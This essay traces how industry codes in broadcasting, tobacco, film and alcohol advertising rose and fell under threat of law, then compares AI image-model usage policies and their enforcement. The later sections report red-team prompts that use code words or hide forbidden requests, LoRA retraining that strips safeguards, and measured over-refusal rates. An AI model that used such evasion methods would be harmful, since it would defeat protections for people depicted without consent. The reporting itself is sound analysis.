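The sanction needed also depends on the number of firms. In an industry of three, a defector would lose 1 instead of 0.3, so a sanction a little above 1 would deter it. Ten firms might need no sanction if lawmakers reacted to the single worst advertisement, because one defector would then bring back the whole risk and lose 3 to save 2. That works only while the other nine comply. Once one firm has defected for good, the rest lose 2 each by complying and don't reduce the risk.

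In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies adopted in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The trade association promoted the programme but relied on members' goodwill and did not expel those that fell short. King and Lenox found that members were improving their emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. Heavier polluters were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more need of a good reputation.

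In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions as a remedy. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator uses persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and at the top it can close the business. They apply the same idea to whole industries, which start with self-regulation and face stricter systems if it fails. The severe penalty at the top makes businesses listen at the bottom. The middle steps matter as much, because stations know that a regulator whose only sanction is revoking a licence won't use it over one vulgar joke.

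### Cigarettes on American television

The cigarette companies faced something like the ten-firm problem before they had a code. When studies linking smoking to lung cancer reached the newspapers in the early 1950s, some companies played on smokers' fears in their advertising. Philip Morris said that its cigarette "Takes the Fear Out of Smoking". According to an FTC economic history of this advertising, the two largest companies, with 59% of the market, stayed out of it, while the four smaller ones used it. Cigarette sales per head fell by 2.8% in 1953 and by 6.1% in 1954. The cancer studies must have caused some of this, but the business press also blamed the advertisements. Yet Brown and Williamson, the most aggressive advertiser of filter cigarettes, was the only one of the six big companies to gain sales in 1954. When Philip Morris once toned down its advertising, its sales faltered and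 it went back to playing on smokers' fears.

The health claims were already declining when the FTC told all the major companies in September 1954 to drop any they could not prove. Most quickly agreed, presumably because each now knew its rivals would have to stop too.

In 1964 nine tobacco companies announced a code for their own advertising. Time described it as an attempt to forestall or soften controls that the FTC was about to impose. On paper, the code was stronger than any of the broadcasters' rules. *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis on the code (Pontius, 1966), reprints the text. An administrator with no financial interest in tobacco had to approve advertisements before use and could fine offenders up to $100,000 per violation. Smokers in advertisements had to be at least 25 and could not be well-known athletes.

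The rule on glamour was much weaker. Like the brewers' later rule on success, it barred companies only from representing smoking as "essential to" social prominence, success or sexual attraction. Pontius studied cigarette advertisements from 1950 to 1965 and concluded that most companies had kept their old themes in a form the administrator would approve.

A company could also escape the $100,000 penalty by leaving the code. Lorillard resigned in late March 1966, and within days the trade press reported that the company was preparing a campaign about tar.

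By then Congress had also removed much of the threat of regulation. The 1965 labelling law required a mild health warning on cigarette packs and barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Regulatory Efforts*, the companies dropped the code's enforcement provisions shortly after the law passed. The timing is a little unclear, since the code's administrator was still disputing tar claims with the FTC in April 1966. But firms that adopt a code to avoid regulation have little reason to keep enforcing it once Congress has ruled the regulation out.

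The broadcasters could still have refused cigarette commercials. In February 1969, the FCC proposed to ban them in *Amendment of Part 73 of the Federal Communications Commission Rules* (1969), but said it would first give the industry time to act voluntarily. It asked why broadcasters who turned down hard liquor would accept a product that caused lung cancer. Money is the obvious reason, since stations had never depended on liquor commercials, whereas cigarettes brought in about 8% of television's advertising revenue in 1967, 5.9% of radio's and 11% of the television networks'. (MacCarthy's figure of a tenth for all broadcasting looks slightly high beside these.) The FCC thought stations could absorb the loss, and pointed out that British television companies had made up the revenue within a year of losing cigarette commercials.

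The cigarette companies eventually gave way because of a 1967 FCC ruling that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give significant time to the case against smoking. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling the next year, in an opinion by Judge Bazelon. Stations had to run about one antismoking message for every three cigarette commercials, and cigarette consumption began to fall.

A cigarette company that stopped advertising alone would lose customers to its rivals, but every commercial it ran helped put more antismoking messages on the air, so the companies needed a way to all stop at once. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the nine manufacturers would end their broadcast advertising by September 1970, or at the end of 1969 if the broadcasters agreed, as Time's *Tobacco* reported. The manufacturers asked for protection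 from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, because they feared that broadcasters would sue them for acting together. The offer surprised the broadcasters, who stood to lose some $225 million a year and had proposed phasing the commercials out over three years.

Congress banned cigarette commercials from radio and television instead. It let them run through 1 January 1971, a day longer than planned, so that stations could sell time during the New Year's Day football games, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*.

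Six companies that owned radio stations challenged the law, and the NAB joined them, but no cigarette company did. Gasch (1971), in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*, ruled for the government, reasoning that the stations had lost revenue but could still say whatever they liked about smoking. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, arguing that the ban saved the cigarette companies about $250 million a year in advertising and removed most of the antismoking messages just when they were working. Cigarette consumption turned upward after the ban, and the Surgeon General's report says that Wright's reasoning proved correct. Other things also affect how much people smoke, so the rise alone doesn't prove him right. But the ban clearly hurt the broadcasters more than the cigarette companies.

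The broadcasters could probably have acted earlier without breaking antitrust law. In 1969 American Brands, a cigarette company, asked a federal court to block the NAB's standards against cigarette advertising. The court refused because it thought the standards served the public interest. The case appears in the *Model Voluntary Code of Conduct for Digital Television Broadcasters*, a new American code that the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters proposed in the late 1990s.

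### Thirty years of British agreements

The British government ended cigarette commercials on television in August 1965, using powers it already had over commercial broadcasting. It had been under pressure since the Royal College of Physicians reported on smoking and health in 1962. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of that report, describes a 1962 study that found the cost of tobacco advertising had risen by 50% in 1960.

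For other advertising, ministers preferred to bargain with the tobacco companies. From 1971 they negotiated a series of voluntary agreements, which came to cover health warnings, posters and sports sponsorship. These agreements let ministers announce new restrictions without getting a bill through Parliament, and let the companies give up whatever they valued least.

Sponsorship became more valuable to cigarette companies after they could no longer advertise on television. *Bringing you the best*, a study of the cigarette maker John Player and cricket, quotes market research from 1956 recommending that the brand's parent company recruit smokers aged roughly 15 to 23 and show that sportsmen smoked. From 1969 John Player sponsored a Sunday cricket league, which the BBC televised. The BBC carries no advertising, so sponsorship put the company's name on a channel where it could not have bought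 a commercial.

The agreements remained in place despite considerable evidence against them. In 1992 the Department of Health's chief economic adviser reviewed advertising bans in four countries and concluded that they had reduced smoking, but the Conservative government kept the agreements. Labour won the 1997 election with a manifesto that promised a ban. Its first attempt relied on a European directive, which the European Court of Justice annulled in 2000. Parliament passed the Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act in 2002. Most tobacco advertising ended the following February, though Formula One and other international sports could keep their tobacco sponsors until 2005.

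Tobacco companies elsewhere also conceded more when they thought a law was near. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of smoking policy in West Germany, cites a 1969 industry memo in which the manufacturers were willing to give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great. The 1974 law banned their television and radio advertising and demanded much less than they had expected. In Lebanon, industry planners hoped that a few concessions would "put the matter to bed" for many years, according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*. In India, the industry promoted its own code before the health ministry introduced a bill in 1994, but rejected the version proposed by the country's advertising regulator, which would have banned celebrity testimonials and models holding cigarettes (*Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation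 in India in the 1990s*). The companies wanted a code that reduced the risk of a law as much as possible while restricting them as little as possible, which helps explain why such codes so often leave out the advertising that critics object to most.

### The limit on children's advertising

In 1974 the FCC reviewed the evidence that commercials were harming children's television. It could have written its own limit, but MacCarthy recounts that it accepted as sufficient the nine and a half minutes an hour allowed by the Television Code of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB). Action for Children's Television, which had petitioned for stricter rules, complained that the FCC had worked out the arrangement with the NAB in private. A federal appeals court let the decision stand in 1977.

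This limit was easier to keep than the cigarette code because checking it meant counting minutes of commercials rather than judging how glamorous a smoker looked. It may also have cost broadcasters very little, since advertisers compete for minutes and pay more for each one when every station sells fewer. A station could still gain by running an extra commercial, but its rivals would see it, and the agency that had accepted the limit also renewed the station's licence.

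In 1963 the FCC tried to turn the NAB's general limits on advertising time into law. Broadcasters resisted, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop it. The bill failed in the Senate, but the House's opposition led the FCC to drop the plan. The FCC kept using the limits to decide which licences its staff could renew without asking the commissioners. A station that ran too many commercials risked some delay and attention, which is the kind of small sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

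The code also barred the hosts and cartoon characters of children's programmes from selling products during or next to their own shows. A performers' union sued because its members lost work as a result. A federal court upheld the rule in 1976, finding no sign that the broadcasters had meant to restrict competition.

The broadcasters' limit on children's advertising ended with the Television Code. When the NAB settled the antitrust case against the code in 1982, it also agreed to stop enforcing its standards for advertising time in children's programmes. In 1990 Congress passed the Children's Television Act, which limited commercials in these programmes to ten and a half minutes an hour at weekends and twelve on weekdays. The weekend limit was a minute higher than the broadcasters' own had been.

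### The Family Viewing Hour

The rule that kept adult entertainment out of the early evening began in mid-1974, when the House Appropriations Committee told FCC chairman Richard Wiley to report by the end of the year on what the FCC was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. Wiley did not think the FCC should write a rule, because of the First Amendment, so he called in the networks' Washington representatives and suggested that programmes before nine in the evening should suit children. He later met the heads of the networks, and warned in speeches that legislation or regulation might follow if the industry did nothing.

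CBS took up the idea and asked the NAB to add it to the code. The NAB's code board agreed in February 1975. Its members argued less about the policy than about who would enforce it, and they gave the NAB the final say. The rule took effect that autumn, and most action shows moved to later hours.

On 30 October 1975 the Writers Guild of America and a group of television writers and producers sued. They argued that the broadcasters had not adopted the policy voluntarily and that the government had therefore restricted speech. Norman Lear, the producer of the comedy *All in the Family*, sued separately for damages because his show had moved to nine o'clock, which CBS called an ordinary scheduling decision. The judge reviewed the meetings, speeches and memoranda in detail and ruled in November 1976 that the FCC had pressured the industry into "a programming policy they did not wish to adopt".

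The order still allowed each network to have a family hour if it wanted one. It barred the NAB from enforcing the family hour and the networks from agreeing with the NAB to follow it, because every station had a duty under its licence to choose its own programmes.

In 1979 an appeals court set the ruling aside, holding that the FCC should have considered the dispute first. It also rejected the idea that only the individual station may limit what it broadcasts. As a result, the best-known ruling against government pressure on an industry code is not a binding precedent. In 1983 the FCC found that Wiley, its former chairman, had persuaded the industry without coercing it, but that finding carries limited weight because the FCC was judging itself. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York official's pressure on insurers, the Supreme Court held unanimously that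 officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

The same chairman had pressed the same broadcasters over children's advertising, and that arrangement survived in court. The FCC's power to limit commercials was much less doubtful than its power to decide which dramas could run at eight o'clock. A regulator that could lawfully write a rule itself gains only convenience by asking the industry to write it. But if the regulator could not, the industry's code lets it do indirectly what the Constitution may forbid, so a judge has good reason to examine how the code came about.

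Viewers' groups had more success against violence than the family hour did. From 1976, a coalition that included the national parent-teacher association and the American Medical Association publicly named companies that advertised in violent programmes and threatened to boycott them. Advertisers moved their money elsewhere, and the networks added no new action shows for the 1977–78 season. The coalition then declared victory and turned to other issues, and action shows had returned by the mid-1980s.

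### How an antitrust suit ended the Television Code

In June 1979 the Justice Department sued the NAB under antitrust law. It objected to the code's rules on how many minutes of commercials a station could run, how often commercials could interrupt a programme, and how many products one commercial could advertise. The last rule barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute, so a company that wanted to advertise both its soap and its cat food in thirty seconds had to buy more time. The suit did not challenge the code's rules on sex, crime or smut.

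In March 1982 a federal court ruled that the restriction on products was unlawful regardless of its effects. It left the rules on minutes and interruptions for a trial, because the evidence did not yet show whether they raised the price of advertising. Although the court had struck down only one rule about commercials, the NAB responded by suspending enforcement of the whole code. It settled the case in November and abandoned the code soon afterwards.

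The Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters called the ruling "extremely narrow" and thought a code on content would survive an antitrust challenge. This conclusion suited the committee, which wanted a new code, but the Justice Department had said much the same in 1993 about joint guidelines on television violence.

MacCarthy mentions three reasons why the broadcasters gave up their codes entirely: hostile court rulings, a growing belief among broadcasters that a code would threaten their own free-speech rights, and an FCC that had lost interest in regulating. The last reason may have mattered most, because the NAB had written its codes to prevent government regulation, and in the early 1980s the government was already pulling back on its own.

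The case also showed a risk in following King and Lenox's advice. An industry needs sanctions to stop its members from cheating, but the same sanctions can turn recommendations into an agreement between competitors. The court rejected the NAB's argument that its code was only advisory, because the code's sanctions were credible enough to make it a binding contract. Rules on content carry less of this risk than rules on advertising time, because they don't so obviously raise prices.

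Broadcasters were cautious when Congress began to worry about violence again. In 1990 the NAB issued principles on violence that resembled its old code, but said it would neither interpret nor enforce them. At the end of that year Congress gave the industry a three-year exemption from antitrust law to write joint standards on violence, and the three networks announced theirs in December 1992. Congress was not satisfied, and a 1996 law required new television sets to include a chip that lets parents block programmes by their rating. The law gave the industry a year to devise the ratings before the FCC could step in.

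### Hollywood after 1952

For its first two decades, the Hollywood code helped the studios deal with official censors. Several states and many cities had boards that could cut or ban a film, and in 1915 the Supreme Court had ruled that films were a business without free-speech protection. The Court reversed that position in 1952 in *Burstyn v. Wilson*, holding that the First Amendment protects films and that a state may not ban one for sacrilege. The case concerned Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle*, a short film about a peasant woman who believes she is carrying the child of Saint Joseph. New York had banned it as "sacrilegious".

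The boards survived, but they kept losing in court, and most closed after another defeat in 1965. The studios had less and less reason to fear censorship. They were also losing their cinemas, and with them their power to punish defectors. In the terms of the ten-firm example, the chance of a law and the penalty for defecting were falling together. It is hard to say which mattered more. The code lasted sixteen years after *Burstyn*, so free-speech protection did not end it quickly, but *The Moon Is Blue* did well without a seal only a year after the ruling.

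The studios replaced most of the detailed rules with a short list of general standards in 1966. In April 1968 the Supreme Court decided two cases that revived part of the threat of legal restrictions. It upheld a conviction for selling sexual magazines to a minor, and it struck down a Dallas film classification ordinance only because the wording was too vague. A city with a more precise ordinance could presumably have kept children out of particular films. The studios introduced age ratings that November. Once again they had written rules to head off a law, but this time both the rules and the law they feared were about who could watch a film.

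### Canada hands over its script review

In Canada, the government first reviewed commercials itself, then passed the job to the industry. For years the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, read the script of every beer, wine and cider commercial before broadcast. According to a CRTC public notice (1995), advertisers submitted scripts at least seven working days before a meeting held every two weeks, where staff reviewed them with advisers from the broadcasters and the health department. Each approval lasted one year.

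In June 1995, a federal court struck down the ban on television commercials for spirits because it violated the distillers' freedom of expression. The CRTC, which reviewed scripts for alcohol commercials in advance, expected more of them from distillers and American brewers at a time when the government was cutting its budget. Broadcasters suggested that the Canadian Advertising Foundation, an industry body that already cleared food commercials, take over the reviews. The CRTC asked the public whether to accept this offer or end advance review. It later gave up its own review, and the industry body took over.

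The CRTC kept control of its alcohol code, which broadcasters still had to obey, and proposed in the same notice to make parts of it stricter. Among other things, the draft prohibited any scene that gave the impression that someone was drinking or had been. The foundation could be an ordinary reviewer with modest powers because a broadcaster that ignored its advice and broke the code would have to answer to the CRTC.

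### When does a law replace a code?

These cases suggest that a law replaces a code when lawmakers can pass one that the courts will uphold, when the code has not addressed the main complaint, and when the industry cannot stop the law or no longer wants to.

In the ten-firm example, the chance of a law is close to zero if lawmakers have no power to act. The chance falls if the code addresses the complaint, but it stays high if members cheat or if the code leaves out the profitable practice that people are complaining about. The chance also depends on how hard the firms fight, which in turn depends on what the law would cost them.

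| Case | Could lawmakers act? | Was the main complaint unanswered? | Could the industry stop a law? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarette commercials | Yes | Yes | Cigarette companies stopped trying | Law from 1971 |
| UK tobacco agreements | Yes | Yes | Until 1997 | Law from 2003 |
| US limits on advertising time, 1963 | Probably | Partly | Yes | Code held until 1982 |
| US children's advertising | Yes | Partly | Not tested in 1974 | Code held until 1982, law in 1990 |
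| Family Viewing Hour | Doubtful | Partly | Not tested | Court barred enforcement in 1976 |
| Television Code as a whole | For some rules | Little pressure by 1982 | Not tested | Abandoned after antitrust suit |
| Hollywood code after 1952 | Less and less | For some groups | The courts did so | Age ratings in 1968 |
| Canadian alcohol commercials | They already had | No | Not relevant | Industry took over script review |

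Both tobacco cases meet all the conditions, but the conditions don't fully explain either one. In Britain, lawmakers had the power and plenty of reason to act from the early 1970s, yet they passed no ban for thirty years. The conditions explain why a ban was possible, but its timing depended on an election. In the United States, the cigarette companies had come to want a law, whereas the explanation assumes that a law hurts the firms it applies to. The ban helped them in a way their own code could not, because companies could resign from the code but had to obey the ban.

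Children's advertising also fits this pattern, though not obviously. While the code limited commercials, the FCC saw no need for a rule. After the antitrust settlement removed the limit, complaints resumed, and Congress took eight years to act.

The end of the Television Code does not fit this pattern. It ended because of a lawsuit over the price of advertising, and no legislature had wanted to replace it. An industry can lose a code over a clause unrelated to content, even if the content rules satisfy every critic.

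Hollywood shows that a code can fail even after the threat of law disappears. Suppose that full compliance always removes three-fifths of the risk, as it does in the ten-firm example. The code is then worth its cost of 2 only if the chance of a law starts above one in three. Below that, the firms would do better to drop the code even if nobody cheated. A code therefore lasts longest when a law remains likely enough to worry the industry but does not pass. That threat is hard to maintain through speeches and hearings, because politicians lose interest. The Canadian and British arrangements for broadcast alcohol advertising are steadier because the regulator keeps its power even in years when nobody is angry.

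The American distillers are the hardest case to explain. Their code kept their commercials off the air for decades with no law requiring it. In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, ran a whisky commercial on a television station in Texas. The trade association did not punish Seagram, and in November it dropped the ban for everyone, complaining that beer and wine had never faced one. President Clinton objected and the chairman of the FCC wanted an inquiry, so a law seemed at least possible, but Congress did not pass one. One reason may be that the big television networks preserved most of the ban's effect by continuing to refuse liquor commercials for more than a decade, apart from a brief experiment at NBC.

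## What do image and video model providers forbid, and how do they enforce it?

Most of the main providers' usage policies cover text as well as pictures. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November, apply to everything the company offers, including ChatGPT, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is just as general. Midjourney is known mainly for images, and its *Community Guidelines* are closer to the old broadcasting codes in their detail. The *Usage Policy* (2026) of Black Forest Labs, a German company, covers its FLUX family of open-weight models. SpaceXSI (2026), Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI, has a policy for its chatbot Grok, which makes images and video.

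| Subject | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | Midjourney | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults | Sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content | Explicit content, such as pornography | Real people only | All nudity and "sexualized imagery" | Real people without documented consent |
| Minors | Any sexualisation | Sexual abuse or exploitation | Sexualisation or exploitation | Any sexualisation | Any sexual, violent or harmful depiction |
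| Real people | Likeness without consent that "could confuse authenticity" | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Deceptive impersonation, defamation, "false light" | Images that could be used to harass or defame | Abusive or misleading realistic images without consent |
| Violence | Use of the service for violence or terrorism | Violence or incitement to it | Promoting serious harm to human life | Gore, including blood | Only for minors |
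| Hateful images | Harassment, hate-based violence | Hatred or hate speech | No specific clause | Images that can seem racist or homophobic | No specific clause |
| Politics | Campaigning, lobbying, election interference | Misleading claims meant to deceive | No specific clause | Campaign images, influencing elections | Campaigning, misleading voters |
| Copyrighted characters | Infringing intellectual property | Violating intellectual property | Violating copyright or trademark | General duty to respect others' rights | Infringing intellectual property |

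The five companies agree closely only about sexual images of children, and their rules on sexual images of adults differ widely. Midjourney wants everything on its service to be "Safe For Work", while SpaceXSI has no clause against nudity in pictures of invented people. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Cinemas, however, check the ages of people going to see R-rated films.

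OpenAI, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs forbid political campaign material even if it is true, while Google forbids only misleading political claims. All five providers forbid infringement, but none mentions fictional characters by name or type. Users must therefore work out for themselves whether a drawing of a famous cartoon character infringes, which can depend on whether they have a licence or whether the drawing is a parody.

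Meta's Community Standards, which govern posts on Facebook and Instagram, also apply to AI-generated content, according to the company's *Policies* page. Meta AI, its chatbot and image tool, has separate terms of service, which eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, summarises as prohibiting harmful, discriminatory or sexual material.

### Old forms, and a new reliance on consent

Midjourney has the plainest bans on specific things. Its examples of adult content include "people in showers, on toilets, etc.", and its examples of gore include severed limbs and pestilence. Software can look for a shower, but the list also excludes harmless pictures, such as an advertisement for shower gel or a boxer with a nosebleed, as Hollywood's ban on silhouettes did. The "etc." means that users can't rely on the list being complete.

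SpaceXSI's ban on showing people "in a pornographic manner" concerns how they are depicted, while the rules on deception mostly concern the effect on viewers. Black Forest Labs forbids false depictions "likely to deceive a reasonable viewer", a standard close to the brewers' test of a reasonable adult consumer. OpenAI's rule on confusion about authenticity does not specify who has to be confused. Midjourney goes furthest by forbidding images that "can be viewed as" racist, homophobic or disturbing. Somebody could find almost any picture disturbing, so this rule has the same fault as the broadcasters' ban on jokes that only part of the audience understood.

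Most of the remaining clauses depend on context, much of which the picture doesn't show. Four of Google's clauses on misinformation end with the words "in order to deceive", but the same fake photograph of a flooded city could be used in a film-maker's storyboard or to start a hoax. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Like the old exception for drinking that the plot required, this one is easy to claim, because the person who wants the picture also writes the explanation.

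Consent matters much more in these policies than it did in the film and broadcasting codes. Film actors had usually agreed to appear, so reviewers could concentrate on the audience, but a model can depict people without their knowledge. Black Forest Labs asks for consent that is "verified, documented, and informed". In principle, a reviewer could check that from paperwork, like the brewers' proof of age, but couldn't tell from a photograph alone whether its subject had agreed to let someone alter it.

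Few providers ban content for what it implies. OpenAI uses the word "imply" only in barring developers from suggesting that an AI has professional credentials. SpaceXSI's ban on portraying a person in a "false light" comes closest to such a ban, since American lawyers use the phrase for publicity that gives a misleading impression of someone. Midjourney may act against users who violate "the spirit of these guidelines" without breaking a written rule, and the British advertising code has a similar clause.

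### The more detailed rules behind the policies

A user who reads only the published policy won't know what the model will draw. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that told staff and contractors how Meta AI should handle particular requests. According to Global News, it covered three requests for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift. Meta AI should reject two of them outright. If asked for a topless Swift covering her breasts with her hands, it could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The document included a sample picture with a fish about the size of a tuna.

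That third request avoids full exposure, so a user could argue that it complied with a ban on nudity alone. Meta still treated it as a request for a sexual picture. On violence, the same document drew the line between a threat and an injury. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, when asked for a picture of a man disembowelling a woman, Meta AI instead shows a man threatening her with a chainsaw. This leaves the rest to the imagination, much as Breen's staff did in *Casablanca*. For the request "kids fighting", a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face was acceptable. Black Forest Labs' current policy prohibits violent depictions of minors, so it seems to forbid that picture.

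OpenAI also enforces more than its general policy mentions. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a technical report on the safety of an image model released in September 2026, lists religious figures and religious satire among the subjects its safeguards should cover. The usage policy has no clause on either. A cartoonist who asks the model to draw a prophet will therefore learn of the rule only if the request is refused. The text of Hollywood's code didn't tell producers everything they needed to know either, but they could write to Breen's office and get an answer with reasons.

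### From a written rule to a blocked image

Providers enforce their rules at several points, and each catches something different.

| Stage | What it can examine | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Pictures the model will learn from | Ideas the model combines or users add later |
| Refusal training | Kinds of request the trainers thought of | Requests in unfamiliar wording |
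| Checks on prompts and uploads | The user's words and photographs | What the model will actually draw |
| Output filter | The finished picture | Consent, purpose and later use |
| Provenance mark | Whether an AI tool made the file | Whether the picture breaks a rule |
| Action against accounts | A user's requests over time | Anyone running a downloaded copy |

The first stage of enforcement is filtering the training data. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes removing known child abuse images, along with several categories of adult nudity and pornography. Removing the adult material matters because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on images of naked adults and clothed children may be able to produce an illegal image unlike any in its training data.

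Next, Black Forest Labs trains the model further to suppress certain concepts, so that it leaves out part of what was requested, crops the picture or obscures the forbidden part. The company hired the firm Cinder to test this on five models with nearly 4,000 prompts. Some prompts directly requested sexual images of real people or children. Others used code words, hid the request in an innocent scene, requested a visual substitute, or tried to assemble a forbidden picture from permitted parts. Human raters classified the results. The extra training reduced failures by 77% to 98%, and the finished models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models.

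Those figures are encouraging but incomplete. Black Forest Labs reported the results only relative to the worst performer, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so they don't show how often FLUX itself fails. Cinder also didn't measure what happens when users retrain a model to undo its safeguards, which they can do with a small add-on file called a LoRA. Black Forest Labs expects that to be harder with FLUX than with rival models, but accepts that it can't recall every copy if someone finds a weakness after release.

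A provider that runs the model on its own computers has more chances to enforce its rules. In ChatGPT, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy and may refuse it. A second model then checks the prompt together with any uploaded photographs, because "put her in this outfit" can be harmless or abusive depending on the pictures. If the request passes, the image model generates the picture and the second model checks it before the user sees it. For Sora, its video product, OpenAI also checked several frames of each clip and a transcript of the speech.

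OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of the two Images 2.5 models, 77% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that reached the user. Among the prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, about one in 170 sexual prompts got through, compared with more than one in five in the category OpenAI calls "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing". A filter can detect nudity in a picture, but whether the picture helps someone commit a crime depends on how they use it. The gap is roughly what one would expect from how the older codes' rules on objects and effects worked in practice.

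The test included only prompts the system should block, so it didn't measure how many harmless requests the system refused. OpenAI (2025) measured both failures and over-refusals in its report on an earlier image model, and found that adding chatbot refusals to the other checks reduced unsafe pictures but increased over-refusal. Any provider can lower its failure rate by refusing more requests, so a failure rate is hard to interpret on its own, like a compliance rate without the text of the code.

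Users make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's figure in The Next Web. If even one in every 100,000 were forbidden, that would be more than 30,000 a week. OpenAI has since released a newer version, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

Companies also use specialised tools to detect child abuse images. OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and uses a classifier from the American child-protection charity Thorn to look for new ones. Tech Policy Press counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market and argues that their makers should publish how accurate the classifiers are, including on AI-generated pictures. OpenAI's safety page now lists a report on the company's own classifier.

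Provenance marks help people identify AI-generated images but don't stop anyone from making them. OpenAI attaches a signed record of origin to each file, using the C2PA industry standard, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. The record is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot, so the watermark serves as a backup. SpaceXSI and Black Forest Labs both forbid users from removing such marks. A mark can expose a hoax if viewers or platforms check it, but it does little for a woman depicted in a fake nude photograph, who may be humiliated even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

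The last stage of enforcement is action against the user. Midjourney can issue a warning, then a time-out, then a ban, a small version of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. It threatens "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people with its editing tool, and gives no refund. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* rules for developers, automated systems scan for violations and staff investigate projects that repeatedly raise suspicion. OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Black Forest Labs report child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, so a user may also have to deal with the police.

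People who download FLUX and run it at home have no account for Black Forest Labs to close. The company releases its most capable open models under licences that forbid unlawful use and require filters, and it sends takedown requests to websites that misuse them. Two of its smaller models are available under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence with no rules on content. The company says its small models had the fewest weaknesses in Cinder's tests, which may be why it was willing to release these two without content rules.

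### How can a provider check consent?

The easiest way to enforce a consent rule is to ask users to confirm that they have consent. In its last months, Sora let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos once they had attested that the people pictured agreed. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) adds that these videos were subject to stricter limits than others, presumably because users could lie about having consent.

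Sora's "characters" feature let people record their own face and voice, choose who could use them, see every video that used their likeness, including unpublished drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. Such controls protect people who sign up. For everyone else, the provider still has to recognise that a picture shows a real person, which is much easier with a film star than with a classmate.

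Under terms published in July 2025, users who wanted pictures of themselves first took live photographs, and Meta's software compared the faces in these with those in any photographs they added later (Meta, 2025). This establishes that the user is the person in the picture, but only for users who want to depict themselves.

### Revisions since 2025

OpenAI loosened its image rules in March 2025, when it launched a new image generator inside ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, said it was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, highlighted her view that employees of AI companies should not be the arbiters of what people may create. In one of Jang's examples, OpenAI would try to block swastikas in propaganda but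 allow them in history lessons.

In the terms of the older codes, OpenAI was replacing flat bans with rules on treatment and context, which require more judgment from reviewers. Jang's reasons may not have been the only ones. The Decoder reported that the change came amid political pressure on American AI companies to moderate less. The same article reports that OpenAI compromised on art by blocking artists' names in prompts but allowing studios' styles. Software can check a prompt for a name far more easily than it can judge whether a picture copies too much. However, ChatGPT sometimes refused studio styles too.

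OpenAI also began to let users depict public figures unless the person objected. By July 2025, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) let public figures opt out through a form and prohibited editing images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Users could therefore use a text description to generate a picture of a politician who had not opted out, but they needed that politician's consent to edit a real photograph. OpenAI's general policy now forbids using a person's likeness without consent only where it might confuse people about what is authentic. That wording dates back at least to the early October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*.

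OpenAI chose the opposite default for video. It launched the Sora 2 model and an app for sharing clips on 30 September 2025, and tried to block depictions of living public figures who had not signed up. OpenAI later said its rules were stricter than for still images because of Sora's realism, motion and sound. It was less cautious with fictional characters, which it allowed at first unless copyright owners asked to keep them out. The app quickly filled with famous cartoon characters, and within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised owners control closer to an opt-in. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora.

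The consent rule also did not cover people who had died. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until OpenAI blocked this in October at the request of King's estate (Columbia Scanner, *OpenAI takes away ability to make Martin Luther King Jr. videos*, 2025). OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards for historical figures. The most detailed version of Sora's likeness rules dates from 23 March 2026, and OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April.

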